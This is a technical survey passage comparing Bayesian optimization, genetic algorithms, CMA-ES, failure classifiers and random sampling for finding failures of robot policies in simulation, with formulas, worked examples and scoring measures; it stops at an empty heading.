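# Bayesian optimization versus random sampling for finding robot policy failures: the published comparisons

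## Searching for policy failures and scoring the search

A robot policy is a controller that turns observations, such as camera images or laser range readings, into actions. Many policies are now neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights where it will fail. Engineers therefore test policies by running them, mostly in simulation. In *FATE-VLA*, a study of robot arms, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) call large-scale searches for failures on real robots impractical because of cost, the effort of resetting each scene, safety risks and limited hardware.

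Falsification is testing that looks for a situation in which the policy violates a stated requirement. A falsifier is a program that runs this search. The simplest falsifier draws situations at random until the policy fails. Others train a surrogate, a model that takes little compute to run and predicts the outcome of simulations not yet run, and use its predictions to choose the next simulation. Bayesian optimization is the best-known method of this kind. Training a surrogate should help, and the published comparisons are meant to measure how much it helps over random sampling with the same number of simulations. The answer depends partly on what is counted.

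### A car and three obstacles

In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated car on a winding track. The car's policy, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), receives a laser scan of the track up to two units ahead and sets the acceleration and steering. The car should reach the end of the track without hitting anything. The tester chooses where to put three round obstacles, each with two coordinates, so six numbers fully specify a test. These numbers are the scenario parameters, their count is the dimension $d$ (here 6), and one choice of all six is a scenario $x$.

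Because the track bends, simple ranges for the two map coordinates would put some obstacles off the road. For one of their falsifiers, Elimelech and colleagues instead described each obstacle by its distance along the track and its closeness to the right shoulder, which gives every parameter a fixed range. Rescaling each range to 0 to 1 turns the set of all scenarios into a six-dimensional cube.

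A simulation ends in a pass or a failure, but that verdict alone throws away the difference between a comfortable pass and a near miss. The safety margin keeps it. For the car, a simple margin is the smallest distance to any obstacle during the run, minus the distance at which the two collide:

$$m(x) = \min_{t,\,i} \lVert q_t - o_i \rVert - c$$

Here $q_t$ is the car's position at time $t$, $o_i$ is the centre of obstacle $i$, and $c$ is the collision distance. The obstacles have radius 0.1. If we treat the car as a disc of radius 0.2, then $c = 0.3$. A run whose closest approach is 0.45 has a margin of 0.15, and a run whose closest approach is 0.28 has a margin of −0.02, which is a crash. (Elimelech and colleagues measure from the car's actual outline and count the track's shoulders as well as the obstacles.)

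The same idea covers other requirements. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes falsification as minimizing a cost, with a failure wherever the cost drops below a threshold. For collision avoidance, the usual cost is the distance of closest approach. Researchers write more complex requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, and compute the margin from the formula. Much of the literature calls this margin "robustness". In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2023), a car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 time units, and the margin is the smallest value of 120 minus the speed over that period.

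Such margins can mislead when a requirement mixes units. Peltomäki and Porres give the example of a requirement that a car's speed stay below 50 for a while or that its engine exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point. The speed never passes 5, so the margin is 45. Dividing it by 50, the largest margin the speed condition allows, gives 0.9. Dividing it by 2,100, the largest margin the engine condition allows, gives about 0.02, which looks like a near failure and would lead a falsifier to run its tests in the wrong place.

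The simulation budget, written $N$, is the number of simulations a falsifier may run. Comparisons treat simulations as the scarce resource because running one usually takes far longer than choosing what to simulate. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 2000, a reprint of their 1979 paper) mentions programs that needed several hours to produce a single output. When the simulator is fast or the falsifier is slow, for instance because it retrains neural networks between tests, the fairer measure is clock time to the first failure, which *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) calls "F-time".

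The difficulty of the search depends mostly on the base failure rate $p$, the share of uniformly drawn scenarios in which the policy fails, and $p$ varies widely between studies. Elimelech and colleagues needed 182 random scenarios on average to make their car crash, so $p$ was roughly 0.5%. In *VERIFAI*, a paper on a testing toolkit, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) drew 1,000 random settings for a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart, and it failed in 38 of them. Kanwal and colleagues tested four vision-language-action (VLA) models, policies that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, on picking up an object. The best of the four failed in about 36% of random scenes and the worst in 95%, which leaves little room for any search method to improve on random sampling for the worst model. The base failure rate also depends on the parameter ranges the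 tester allows, so it reflects the test set-up as much as the policy.

### Sampling without feedback

Dreossi and colleagues call a sampler active if it uses simulation results and passive if it doesn't. Nearly all the baselines in this literature are passive.

Random sampling draws each scenario independently and uniformly from the allowed ranges. It needs no tuning and can be stopped at any time. However, some regions of the cube get several tests by chance while others get none.

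A grid removes the clumps by trying every combination of a few fixed values per parameter, but it is nearly useless for the car. With six parameters, two values each take $2^6 = 64$ simulations, three take 729 and ten take a million. A tester limited to 200 simulations could run only the two-value grid, which would place each obstacle at just two distances along the track.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads the values of each parameter without trying all the combinations. As McKay and colleagues define it, the method divides the range of every parameter into $N$ equally likely intervals, draws one value from each interval, and matches the values of different parameters at random. With $N = 100$, the first, second and third obstacles each land exactly once in every hundredth of the track's length. The method helps when only a few parameters appreciably affect the outcome (their number is the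 effective dimension), because it covers the range of each one evenly, whichever parameters they are.

McKay and colleagues tested Latin hypercube sampling on a simulation of a bursting water pipe with four inputs, using 16 runs per sample and 50 repetitions. The standard deviation of their estimate of the average pressure was about a quarter of that from random sampling. This is a large gain, but estimating an average is a different task from finding a small region of failures. Their proof that the method beats random sampling assumes that the output only rises or only falls as each input increases. The car's margin surely violates that assumption, since moving an obstacle across the road brings it towards the car's path and then away again.

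Low-discrepancy sampling spreads whole scenarios evenly through the cube by a fixed rule. The Halton sequence is the common choice. To get the $i$-th point, write $i$ in base 2, reverse the digits and put them behind the point: this is the first coordinate. Do the same in base 3 for the second coordinate, and continue with one prime number per parameter. LaValle, in *Low-discrepancy sampling methods*, part of a robotics textbook, gives the formula. If $i = a_0 + a_1 b + a_2 b^2 + \dots$ in base $b$, the coordinate is $a_0/b + a_1/b^2 + a_2/b^3 + \dots$. The first six points in two dimensions are:

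| $i$ | in base 2 | first coordinate | in base 3 | second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 3/4 | 10 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 1/8 | 11 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 101 | 5/8 | 12 | 7/9 |
| 6 | 110 | 3/8 | 20 | 2/9 |

Each new point falls into a gap that the earlier ones left. The car needs the six bases 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The last two already cause a problem in the first ten points, because the numbers 1 to 10 have a single digit in both bases. The last two coordinates of those points are therefore (1/11, 1/13), (2/11, 2/13) and so on, all on one straight line. If those coordinates place the third obstacle, it only moves along one diagonal across the road for ten tests. Practitioners drop the early points or scramble the digits to avoid this. LaValle warns that Halton points get substantially worse in higher dimensions, for example beyond 10.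 According to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), Sobol sequences, which are closely related, use base 2 for every parameter and permute the order of the values.

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) argues that even coverage gives a better chance of finding failures quickly and more variety among the failures found. *Paracosm* (2019), which presents a testing tool for self-driving systems, makes Halton sequences the default because the same number of random tests tends to leave larger gaps. In *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021) agree about the coverage but point out that an even spread puts most of the tests in large regions where the margin hardly changes.

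Adaptive random testing falls between passive and active methods because it chooses each test using the locations of earlier tests but not their results. It draws a handful of random candidates and runs the one farthest from its nearest already-tested neighbour.

### Scoring the search

The most direct score is the number of failures found in $N$ simulations. Software testers call its expected value the E-measure. Kanwal and colleagues report it as a rate, the share of 200 generated scenes in which the robot arm fails to grasp and lift the object. A falsifier can raise this score by repeatedly testing similar scenes, and *VPP-ART* (2021) notes the standard objection that many failures may come from one fault. To guard against this, Kanwal and colleagues also report how much of the desk the failing runs cover and how many of the seven test objects the arm failed on at least once.

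Tests to first failure, or the F-measure, is the number of simulations run up to and including the first failure. It suits a developer who stops at the first failure, repairs the policy and starts again.

The hit rate, also called the P-measure or falsification rate, is the share of a method's repeated runs that find at least one failure within the budget. Most falsifiers involve chance, so one successful run is little evidence of how reliably a method finds failures. The hit rate separates methods only on hard problems. If the policy fails in a few per cent of scenarios and the budget is a few hundred simulations, almost every run of random sampling will find a failure.

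Entrants in ARCH-COMP, a recurring competition for falsification tools, report the hit rate and the mean number of simulations needed to find a failure. In the 2024 results that *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reprints, the hit rates were nearly the same across tools, while the means varied considerably. Peltomäki and Porres warn that the mean covers only successful runs, so a weak method can look fast. For example, a method that finds no failure in eight of ten runs, and finds one after 10 and 14 simulations in the other two, has a mean of 12. The tables in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) also average over successful runs, with a dash where there were none.

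Peltomäki and Porres use a method from medical statistics. They record an unsuccessful run as "at least $N$" and plot a survival curve, which shows the share of runs that still haven't found a failure after $t$ simulations. The curve ends at one minus the hit rate and falls earlier for faster methods, so one plot shows both hit rate and speed.

The worst margin found is the lowest $m(x)$ among the $N$ simulations. It can still be used to rank methods when none has found a failure, so it is useful for policies that rarely fail. It becomes harder to interpret after the first crash. If the simulator stops at contact, every crash scores about zero, regardless of severity.

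The last score asks for more than a failure. Innes and Ramamoorthy want to know where in the cube a policy is safe, where it is close to failing and where it fails, so they judge a method by the surrogate that its simulations produce. They compare the predicted margin $\hat m$ with the true one at 1,000 evenly spread test points and report the root-mean-square error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{j=1}^{1000} \bigl(m(x_j) - \hat m(x_j)\bigr)^2}$$

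Random sampling doesn't produce a map, so to compare the two methods, researchers must also fit a surrogate to the randomly chosen simulations. The 1,000 reference simulations are in addition to the budget. Researchers can run them for a study, but a tester whose simulator needs a lot of time or compute usually cannot.

These scores can rank the same methods differently. In the following invented example, each method gets ten runs of 100 simulations. Method A keeps testing near any failure it has found, and method B spreads its tests out.

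| Score | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found per run, average | 18 | 2 | A |
| Hit rate | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | B |
| Tests to first failure, successful runs only | 20 | 45 | A |
| Tests to first failure, unsuccessful runs counted as 100 | 52 | 45 | B |
| Worst margin found in any run | −0.20 | −0.05 | A |
| Error of the failure map | 0.15 | 0.06 | B |

A paper could honestly name either method the winner. The third and fourth rows even report the same quantity for the same ten runs, and differ only in how A's four failed searches are handled.

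The car experiment shows a milder disagreement. Elimelech and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search that makes new scenarios by mutating and combining those nearest to failure. It tested more scenarios than uniform random sampling before the first crash, 194 against 182 on average, but took less total simulation effort, with 10,030 policy queries against 11,564, because its simulations were shorter. With only 20 runs per method, neither gap is strong evidence of a difference. The number of random tests needed to hit a rare failure varies from run to run by about as much as its average, so the figure of 182 is uncertain by roughly 40.

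## How adaptive falsifiers choose the next simulation

The genetic algorithm in the car experiment used the margins of earlier simulations to place the obstacles in later ones. Every adaptive falsifier runs a similar loop, simulating scenarios and using the results to choose the next ones until it finds a failure or uses up the budget. The methods differ in how they make that choice. Bayesian optimization (BO) fits a probabilistic model of the margin. Classifiers and neural networks also predict results, but a single classifier or network usually gives no usable measure of its uncertainty. Evolutionary search makes new scenarios from the best old ones without modeling the margin.

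### Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) gives each untried scenario a predicted margin and an uncertainty. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar margins, and a function called the kernel defines how similar. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) gives a common choice, the squared-exponential kernel, with a separate length scale $\ell_i$ for each scenario parameter:

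$$k(x, x') = v \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the margin before any simulation. If two scenarios differ in only one parameter, their margins have a correlation of 0.61 when they are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales, and 0.01 at three. A parameter that barely affects the margin should have a long length scale, so that changing it barely lowers the correlation.

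Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, explains how predictions follow from the kernel. Before any simulation, the GP treats the margins of any set of scenarios as jointly normally distributed, with a common mean $\mu_0$ and the covariances that the kernel gives. Once $n$ margins are known, Bayes' rule leaves a normal distribution for the margin of every other scenario $x$, with this mean and variance:

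$$\mu(x) = \mu_0 + \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mu_0\mathbf{1})$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = v - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}$ holds the $n$ observed margins, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\mathbf{k}$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each simulated scenario, and $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values among the simulated scenarios. The predicted margin starts at $\mu_0$ and moves towards the margins observed nearby. The variance starts at $v$ and shrinks near simulated scenarios. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on which scenarios have been simulated, not on their margins.

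Without a noise term, the GP's uncertainty is zero at any scenario already run. That is wrong for a simulator whose traffic or sensor noise changes from run to run. *BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) therefore adds the noise variance to the diagonal of the covariance matrix $K$, so the GP no longer has to pass exactly through every observation.

The tester seldom knows $v$, $\mu_0$ and the length scales in advance. The usual method is to pick the values that make the observed margins most probable. Frazier warns that this sometimes produces unreasonable values, such as ones that make the modelled margin vary far too quickly, and that a prior distribution over the values can prevent this.

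The acquisition function turns $\mu$ and $\sigma$ into a choice of scenario. The lower-confidence-bound rule runs the scenario with the smallest value of

$$\text{LCB}(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

With $\beta = 0$, the falsifier always runs the scenario with the lowest predicted margin (exploitation). A large $\beta$ makes it favour scenarios whose predicted margin is very uncertain (exploration). Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, set $\beta = \sqrt{0.125 \log(2j+1)}$, where $j$ is the number of simulations. This rises from 0.37 at the first simulation to only 0.97 at the end of their 1,000-simulation budget, so their rule leans towards exploitation throughout.

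Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new simulation would undercut the lowest margin so far, $m^*$, counting zero if it doesn't. Frazier states it for maximizing a function. For minimizing a margin it becomes

$$\text{EI}(x) = (m^* - \mu(x))\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m^* - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

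Both rules look for the lowest margin, but finding a failure only requires a margin below zero. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) therefore chooses the scenario with the highest probability of a negative margin, $\Phi(-\mu(x)/\sigma(x))$. Ramezani and colleagues test this rule and a stricter version that uses the probability of a margin below −1. They also test Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the GP and runs the scenario where that function is lowest.

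Finding the best $x$ under any of these rules is another optimization problem, but it calls the surrogate instead of the simulator. Frazier solves it with a gradient method. Corso and colleagues list dense sampling of the scenario space and simulated annealing, a random walk that gradually settles in low regions.

### One choice worked by hand

Suppose two of the car's three obstacles are fixed, and the tester varies only the third one's position across the road, $x$, from 0 at the left shoulder to 1 at the right. The first two simulations gave margins of 0.45 at $x = 0.2$ and 0.15 at $x = 0.6$. Take $\mu_0 = 0.30$, $v = 0.04$ (a standard deviation of 0.2) and $\ell = 0.2$. The candidates for the third simulation are $x = 0.7$, close to the near miss at 0.6, and $x = 1.0$, at the right shoulder.

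The two simulated positions are 0.4 apart, so their correlation is $\exp(-2) = 0.135$. The correlations with those positions are 0.044 and 0.882 for the candidate at 0.7, and 0.000 and 0.135 for the candidate at 1.0.

The observed margins lie 0.15 above and 0.15 below $\mu_0$. Multiplying these deviations by the inverse of the two-by-two correlation matrix gives weights of $0.15/(1 - 0.135) = 0.173$ and −0.173, and the predicted margins follow:

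$$\mu(0.7) = 0.30 + 0.173\,(0.044 - 0.882) = 0.155$$

$$\mu(1.0) = 0.30 + 0.173\,(0.000 - 0.135) = 0.277$$

For two observations with correlation $\rho$, and a candidate with correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ to them, the variance formula reduces to

$$\sigma^2 = v\left(1 - \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\rho\, r_1 r_2}{1 - \rho^2}\right)$$

This gives $\sigma(0.7) = 0.093$ and $\sigma(1.0) = 0.198$. The uncertainty at 1.0 is almost the full 0.2 that the GP started with. The acquisition functions now give:

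| Rule | $x = 0.7$ | $x = 1.0$ | Next simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound, $\beta = 1$ | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Lower confidence bound, $\beta = 2$ | −0.03 | −0.12 | 1.0 |
| Expected improvement | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.7 |
| Probability of a negative margin | 4.8% | 8.1% | 1.0 |

The same two simulations and the same GP lead to different tests. At 0.7 the car will probably have another near miss, perhaps a slightly closer one. At 1.0 it will probably pass comfortably, but the GP's prediction there is so uncertain that a crash is more likely than at 0.7.

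If only one simulation is left, the probability rule maximizes the chance of ending with a failure, and expected improvement minimizes the average worst margin. With more simulations left, neither rule is clearly optimal, because neither plans beyond the next run. Frazier describes rules that plan further ahead as extremely hard to compute in practice.

The candidate at 1.0 also shows why BO tends to test the ends of the parameter ranges. An end has past simulations on only one side, so the uncertainty there stays high. Ramezani and colleagues note that the effect grows with the number of parameters. Testing the ends helps if the policy fails at extreme values, but otherwise it wastes simulations.

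### What the Gaussian process assumes

The prediction at 0.7 relied on the near miss at 0.6, which is reasonable if the margin changes smoothly. With a driving policy, it may not. If the car steers left of the obstacle when $x$ is above 0.65 and right of it otherwise, the margin may jump at 0.65, making the run at 0.6 a poor guide to the margin at 0.7. Yancosek and Baheri list their reliance on a smooth margin as a limitation. A margin that stays constant over large regions is also a problem, because it gives the GP no slope to fit.

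Frazier lists further conditions under which BO usually works: a continuous function, parameter ranges that form a box or a similarly simple shape, typically no more than 20 of them, and a budget of up to a few hundred evaluations. The car's track-based obstacle parameters meet the box condition.

When the margin is uneven, a falsifier can model only part of the space. TuRBO, which Ramezani and colleagues adapted to falsification, keeps a box around the scenario with the lowest margin so far and fits the GP only inside that box. The box doubles in size after a series of improvements and halves when progress stalls. When it becomes too small, TuRBO starts again with a new box. The margin is more likely to be smooth inside a small box, but TuRBO may miss failures elsewhere until it restarts.

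### Failure classifiers and neural surrogates

A surrogate can also learn pass/fail outcomes instead of margins, as Kanwal and colleagues do for their robot arms. Each training example describes one simulated scene by the object, its position and orientation, and a label of 1 for a failed grasp or 0 for a success. A classifier trained on these examples estimates how likely an untried scene is to fail.

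The simpler falsifier draws a pool of random scenes and sorts them by distance from the nearest scene already run, farthest first. It goes down the list and runs the first scene in which the classifier predicts the policy will fail. If the classifier predicts no failures, the falsifier runs the scene at the top of the list, as adaptive random testing would.

The second falsifier uses a random forest, a set of decision trees trained on different random samples of the data, whose combined output serves as a failure probability. It draws candidates partly from around past failures and partly from the whole space, and gives each candidate $c$ the score

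$$\text{score}(c) = \alpha\, p_{\text{fail}}(c) + (1 - \alpha)\, D(c), \qquad \alpha = \min\left(0.85, \frac{i}{N}\right)$$

Here $D(c)$ is the distance to the nearest scene already run, rescaled so that the closest candidate in the pool gets 0 and the farthest gets 1, and $i$ is the number of the current simulation. The falsifier runs the candidate with the highest score, adds the result to the training data and retrains the forest.

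As the weight $\alpha$ increases, the search shifts from exploration to exploitation. Suppose one candidate has a failure probability of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, and another has 0.5 and 0.8. With a budget of 200, $\alpha$ is 0.1 at the twentieth simulation and the scores are 0.18 and 0.77, so the search picks the second, less familiar scene. From simulation 170 onwards, $\alpha$ is 0.85 and the scores are 0.78 and 0.55, so it picks the first, which is more likely to fail. The distance term serves the same purpose as $\sigma$ in a GP but is cruder, because it measures only how far away a scene is and not whether the surrounding results make it predictable.

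Classifiers handle abrupt changes better. A decision tree splits the data at thresholds, so it can represent a jump in the outcome at some object position. It also doesn't need a well-designed margin, but it learns nothing from near misses.

A neural network can use near misses if it learns to predict the margin itself. Once trained, it can quickly rank thousands of random candidates, or a search algorithm can look for scenarios with low predicted margins and send only the lowest to the simulator. However, a single network predicts one number per scenario and gives no $\sigma$. To get $\sigma$, the developer trains an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights, or on different samples of the data, and uses the mean of their predictions as $\mu$ and the standard deviation as $\sigma$.

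For example, five networks might predict margins of 0.12, 0.15, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.16 for one scenario and −0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.05 for another. The means are close, at 0.14 and 0.15, but the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.15. With $\beta = 1$ the lower confidence bounds are about 0.13 and 0.00, so the falsifier runs the second scenario. The spread measures only how much the predictions differ, and networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong, particularly far from the training scenarios. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests policies trained by reinforcement learning, includes ensembles of ten models among its baselines.

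Some falsifiers use the surrogate in place of the simulator. In *SimFusion* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, one baseline puts an interval around each prediction, whose width is set by the surrogate's mean absolute error on held-out data. If the interval lies entirely on the passing or the failing side, the falsifier accepts the prediction and skips the simulation. With an error of 0.10, it would accept a predicted margin of 0.25 as a pass but would simulate a scenario with a predicted margin of 0.05. The interval is narrow for this purpose because, if the errors are normally distributed, about 42% of them exceed the mean absolute error in size, so some accepted predictions near the pass/fail limit will be wrong.

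Other surrogates imitate the tested system, and the falsifier calculates the margin from their output. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes two tools that use them, both from the ARCH-COMP 2025 competition. ARIsTEO fits a model that predicts the system's next output from its recent inputs and outputs, then repeatedly searches that model for a failure and refines it. FReaK fits a linear model to the system's dynamics. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, it then computes which states the model can reach and solves for the trajectory with the lowest margin. With this kind of surrogate, each simulation supplies a training example at every time step, and the same surrogate can be used if the requirement changes. This approach is probably harder to apply to a policy that reads camera images, because the model would have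 to predict what the camera sees.

### Genetic algorithms and CMA-ES

A genetic algorithm starts by simulating a population of random scenarios. Corso and colleagues describe three operations that produce the next generation. Selection picks pairs of parents, favouring those with low margins. Crossover combines each pair into a new scenario. Mutation then changes the value at a random position in some of the new scenarios.

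Suppose two parents from the car's six-parameter space are (0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.5), where each pair of numbers describes one obstacle. A simple crossover cuts both parents at the same place and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Cutting after the first obstacle gives (0.2, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.5). An arithmetic crossover takes a weighted average of the parents, which with equal weights is (0.25, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.40).

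Another variant adds a multiple of one parent to the other, or subtracts it, and sets any value outside its allowed range to the nearest limit. Adding half of the second parent to the first gives (0.35, 0.55 | 0.70, 1.00 | 1.25, 0.55), and the 1.25 becomes 1. This variant therefore pushes some scenarios to the edges of the allowed ranges.

Crossover is useful when parts of a scenario contribute to failure separately. If one parent's first obstacle forces the car to the right, and the other parent's second obstacle blocks the right side, the child may inherit both. If only an exact arrangement of all three obstacles causes a crash, mixing parents usually breaks that arrangement. The algorithm doesn't need a smooth margin, but low-margin scenarios must be better starting points for finding failures than the others.

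CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, samples each generation from a normal distribution and keeps adjusting that distribution. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes the sampling step in a form equivalent to

$$x_k \sim a + s\,\mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda$$

where $a$ is the centre of the distribution, $s$ is the step size, $C$ is a covariance matrix that sets its shape, and $\lambda$ is the number of scenarios per generation. The falsifier simulates all $\lambda$ scenarios and sorts them by margin. The new centre is a weighted average of the best ones, often about half of them, with the largest weight on the lowest margin.

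The algorithm then updates the distribution's shape. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) divides this update into two parts, one using the steps from the old centre to the best scenarios of the current generation and the other using the path of the centre over several generations. Both stretch the distribution along directions that have lowered the margin. If the car crashes only when two obstacles move together, the distribution becomes long and thin along that combination.

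The step size depends on a second path, $p$, which is a fading sum of the centre's recent moves, rescaled to remove the effect of the distribution's shape:

$$s \leftarrow s \exp\left(\kappa\left(\frac{\lVert p \rVert}{L} - 1\right)\right)$$

$L$ is the average length that $p$ would have if selection were random, about 2.35 for six parameters, and $\kappa$ limits the size of each change. The steps grow when successive moves point the same way, because $p$ is then long, and shrink when the moves cancel out.

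Some falsification papers use a simpler version. Yancosek and Baheri describe an update that takes the plain mean and covariance of the best scenarios, which in their experiments are the best 5 of 20. Suppose the centre is at 0.5 in one parameter and the best scenarios are at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their spread is 0.08 when measured around the new mean of 0.7, but 0.22 when measured from the old centre, as Hansen does. The simpler version therefore narrows the search quickly even when it should keep moving towards higher values, and the search may converge before it reaches a failure.

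CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the margins, so doubling them all or compressing the large ones doesn't affect the search. Hansen recommends the method for rugged functions with jumps, noise and many local minima, where a GP has difficulty. If every scenario in a generation has the same margin, however, selection is effectively random and the centre drifts. CMA-ES also samples from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so the falsifier needs a rule for samples that fall outside the box.

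BEACON, by Yancosek and Baheri, combines BO with evolutionary search. It uses the lower confidence bound to choose 20 simulations within a small box in parameter space. In each parameter, the next box extends one standard deviation either side of the mean of the five lowest-margin scenarios. After two boxes in a row without improvement, the search moves to an unexplored region.

### Warm-up, computing time and parallel runs

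A surrogate needs data before it can guide the search, so the first simulations in the budget $N$ go to a warm-up design. Ramezani and colleagues start with two uniformly random simulations per parameter, which would be 12 for the car and is 80 for their 40-parameter problems. Yancosek and Baheri start BO with 20, regardless of the number of parameters. If the policy fails in 10% of scenarios, 20 random tests have an 88% chance of including at least one failure, so the warm-up usually finds the first failure before BO chooses any simulations.

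A pass/fail classifier needs at least one example of each outcome, so Kanwal and colleagues run adaptive random testing until they have both. With random sampling, this would take an average of $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$ simulations, where $p$ is the base failure rate. That is about three for their best model, which fails 36% of the time, about 20 for their worst, which rarely succeeds, and about 182 for the car. Because training starts only after the first failure is found, the classifier can help find later failures but can't shorten the search for the first. A surrogate trained on margins can start earlier, because it learns from passes too.

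Training data from one test problem can sometimes be reused for another. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) trains a neural network on a single drone mission. For other missions, it rewrites the obstacle positions relative to the flight path, and the same network predicts the results without retraining. An equal-budget comparison should still count the original training simulations.

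Genetic algorithms and CMA-ES have no separate warm-up, but they choose their first generation before they have any results. With 20 scenarios per generation, a budget of 200 simulations allows ten generations, nine of them guided by earlier results. Hansen says that CMA-ES also works with generations as small as nine scenarios, which would allow 22 generations. Smaller generations usually converge faster but are worse at avoiding local minima.

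Computing time matters most for the GP. An exact GP has to factorize the matrix $K$, which takes about $n^3/3$ multiplications for $n$ simulations with the standard method. That is 2.7 million for 200 simulations, 333 million for 1,000 and 333 billion for 10,000. The 10,000-simulation case takes roughly a minute on one processor core, and the falsifier repeats the factorization many times while it fits the length scales. Each prediction's uncertainty takes about $n^2$ more multiplications, and the acquisition function may need thousands of predictions. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) identifies the computing time of GP predictions as its main problem. The GP adds little to the total time for a few hundred driving simulations that take a minute each, but it could easily take longer than the simulations themselves if each finishes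 in milliseconds.

The other methods scale better. A random forest's training time grows slightly faster than the amount of data. The time for one training pass of a neural network grows in proportion to the data, and an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as long. The computing time for a CMA-ES generation depends on the number of parameters and the generation size, not on how many simulations came before.

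The comparison also depends on how many simulations can run in parallel. Random sampling can use any number of machines without losing efficiency, and an evolutionary method can simulate a whole generation at once, but basic BO needs each result before it can choose the next scenario. With 20 machines and 200 simulations to run, random sampling and CMA-ES with generations of 20 both finish in 10 rounds, while basic BO takes 200.

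BO can choose scenarios in batches. Frazier describes a method called the "constant liar", in which the falsifier picks one scenario, assumes a fixed value for its result, usually the GP's own prediction, and then picks the next. This keeps the batch from clustering in one region. Frazier also cites a method that chooses up to 128 scenarios jointly by expected improvement. A falsifier that uses a classifier can run the top-ranked scenarios in its pool, but it needs a distance term, or the batch will consist of near copies of one scenario. In all these cases the falsifier chooses most of the batch without the latest results, so a large batch takes away part of BO's advantage over random sampling.

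## What probability theory says about random and evenly spread tests

Whether a surrogate is worth its warm-up and computing time depends on how well random sampling does without them. We can calculate that from the base failure rate $p$ and the budget $N$, without running an experiment.

### Random sampling

A random scenario makes the policy fail with probability $p$, whatever happened in earlier tests. After one test the search has either ended or is back where it started, so the expected number of tests to first failure, $E$, satisfies $E = 1 + (1-p)E$. All $N$ tests pass with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the hit rate $H$ is the chance that they don't:

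$$E = \frac{1}{p}, \qquad H = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Chen, Kuo and Merkel show in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that the number of tests to first failure follows a geometric distribution, which has a long tail. For the simulated car, which crashed after 182 random tests on average, half of searches would end within 126 tests, but one in twenty would still be running after 540.

| Base failure rate | Expected tests to first failure | Hit rate, $N = 50$ | Hit rate, $N = 200$ | Hit rate, $N = 1{,}000$ |
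|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 99.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 100 | 39.5% | 86.6% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.9% | 18.1% | 63.2% |

Hit rates therefore can't distinguish a falsifier from random sampling when the base failure rate is 10%, but at 0.1% a falsifier has plenty of room to do better.

Neither formula depends on the dimension $d$. The chance that a random test hits a failure region is proportional to the region's volume, regardless of its shape or the number of parameters that describe it. A grid with two values per parameter grows from 64 tests at six parameters to about a trillion at 40, while random sampling needs $1/p$ tests in both cases.

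The formulas assume that tests are drawn independently from the distribution that defines $p$. Robot simulation mostly satisfies this. The formulas still hold with simulator noise if every run gets fresh noise, and $p$ is then the failure probability averaged over scenarios and noise. The choice of parameters matters more, because drawing the car's obstacles uniformly along the track gives different scenarios, and probably a different $p$, than drawing them uniformly on the map. A fair comparison therefore uses the same parameters and ranges for the random baseline as for the falsifier.

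Random sampling also gives an upper bound on $p$ when it finds no failures. If 200 random tests all pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 1.5%, because a higher rate would have produced a failure in at least 95% of such searches. An adaptive search that finds no failures doesn't give such a simple bound, because its tests aren't a representative sample.

### The most a falsifier can gain

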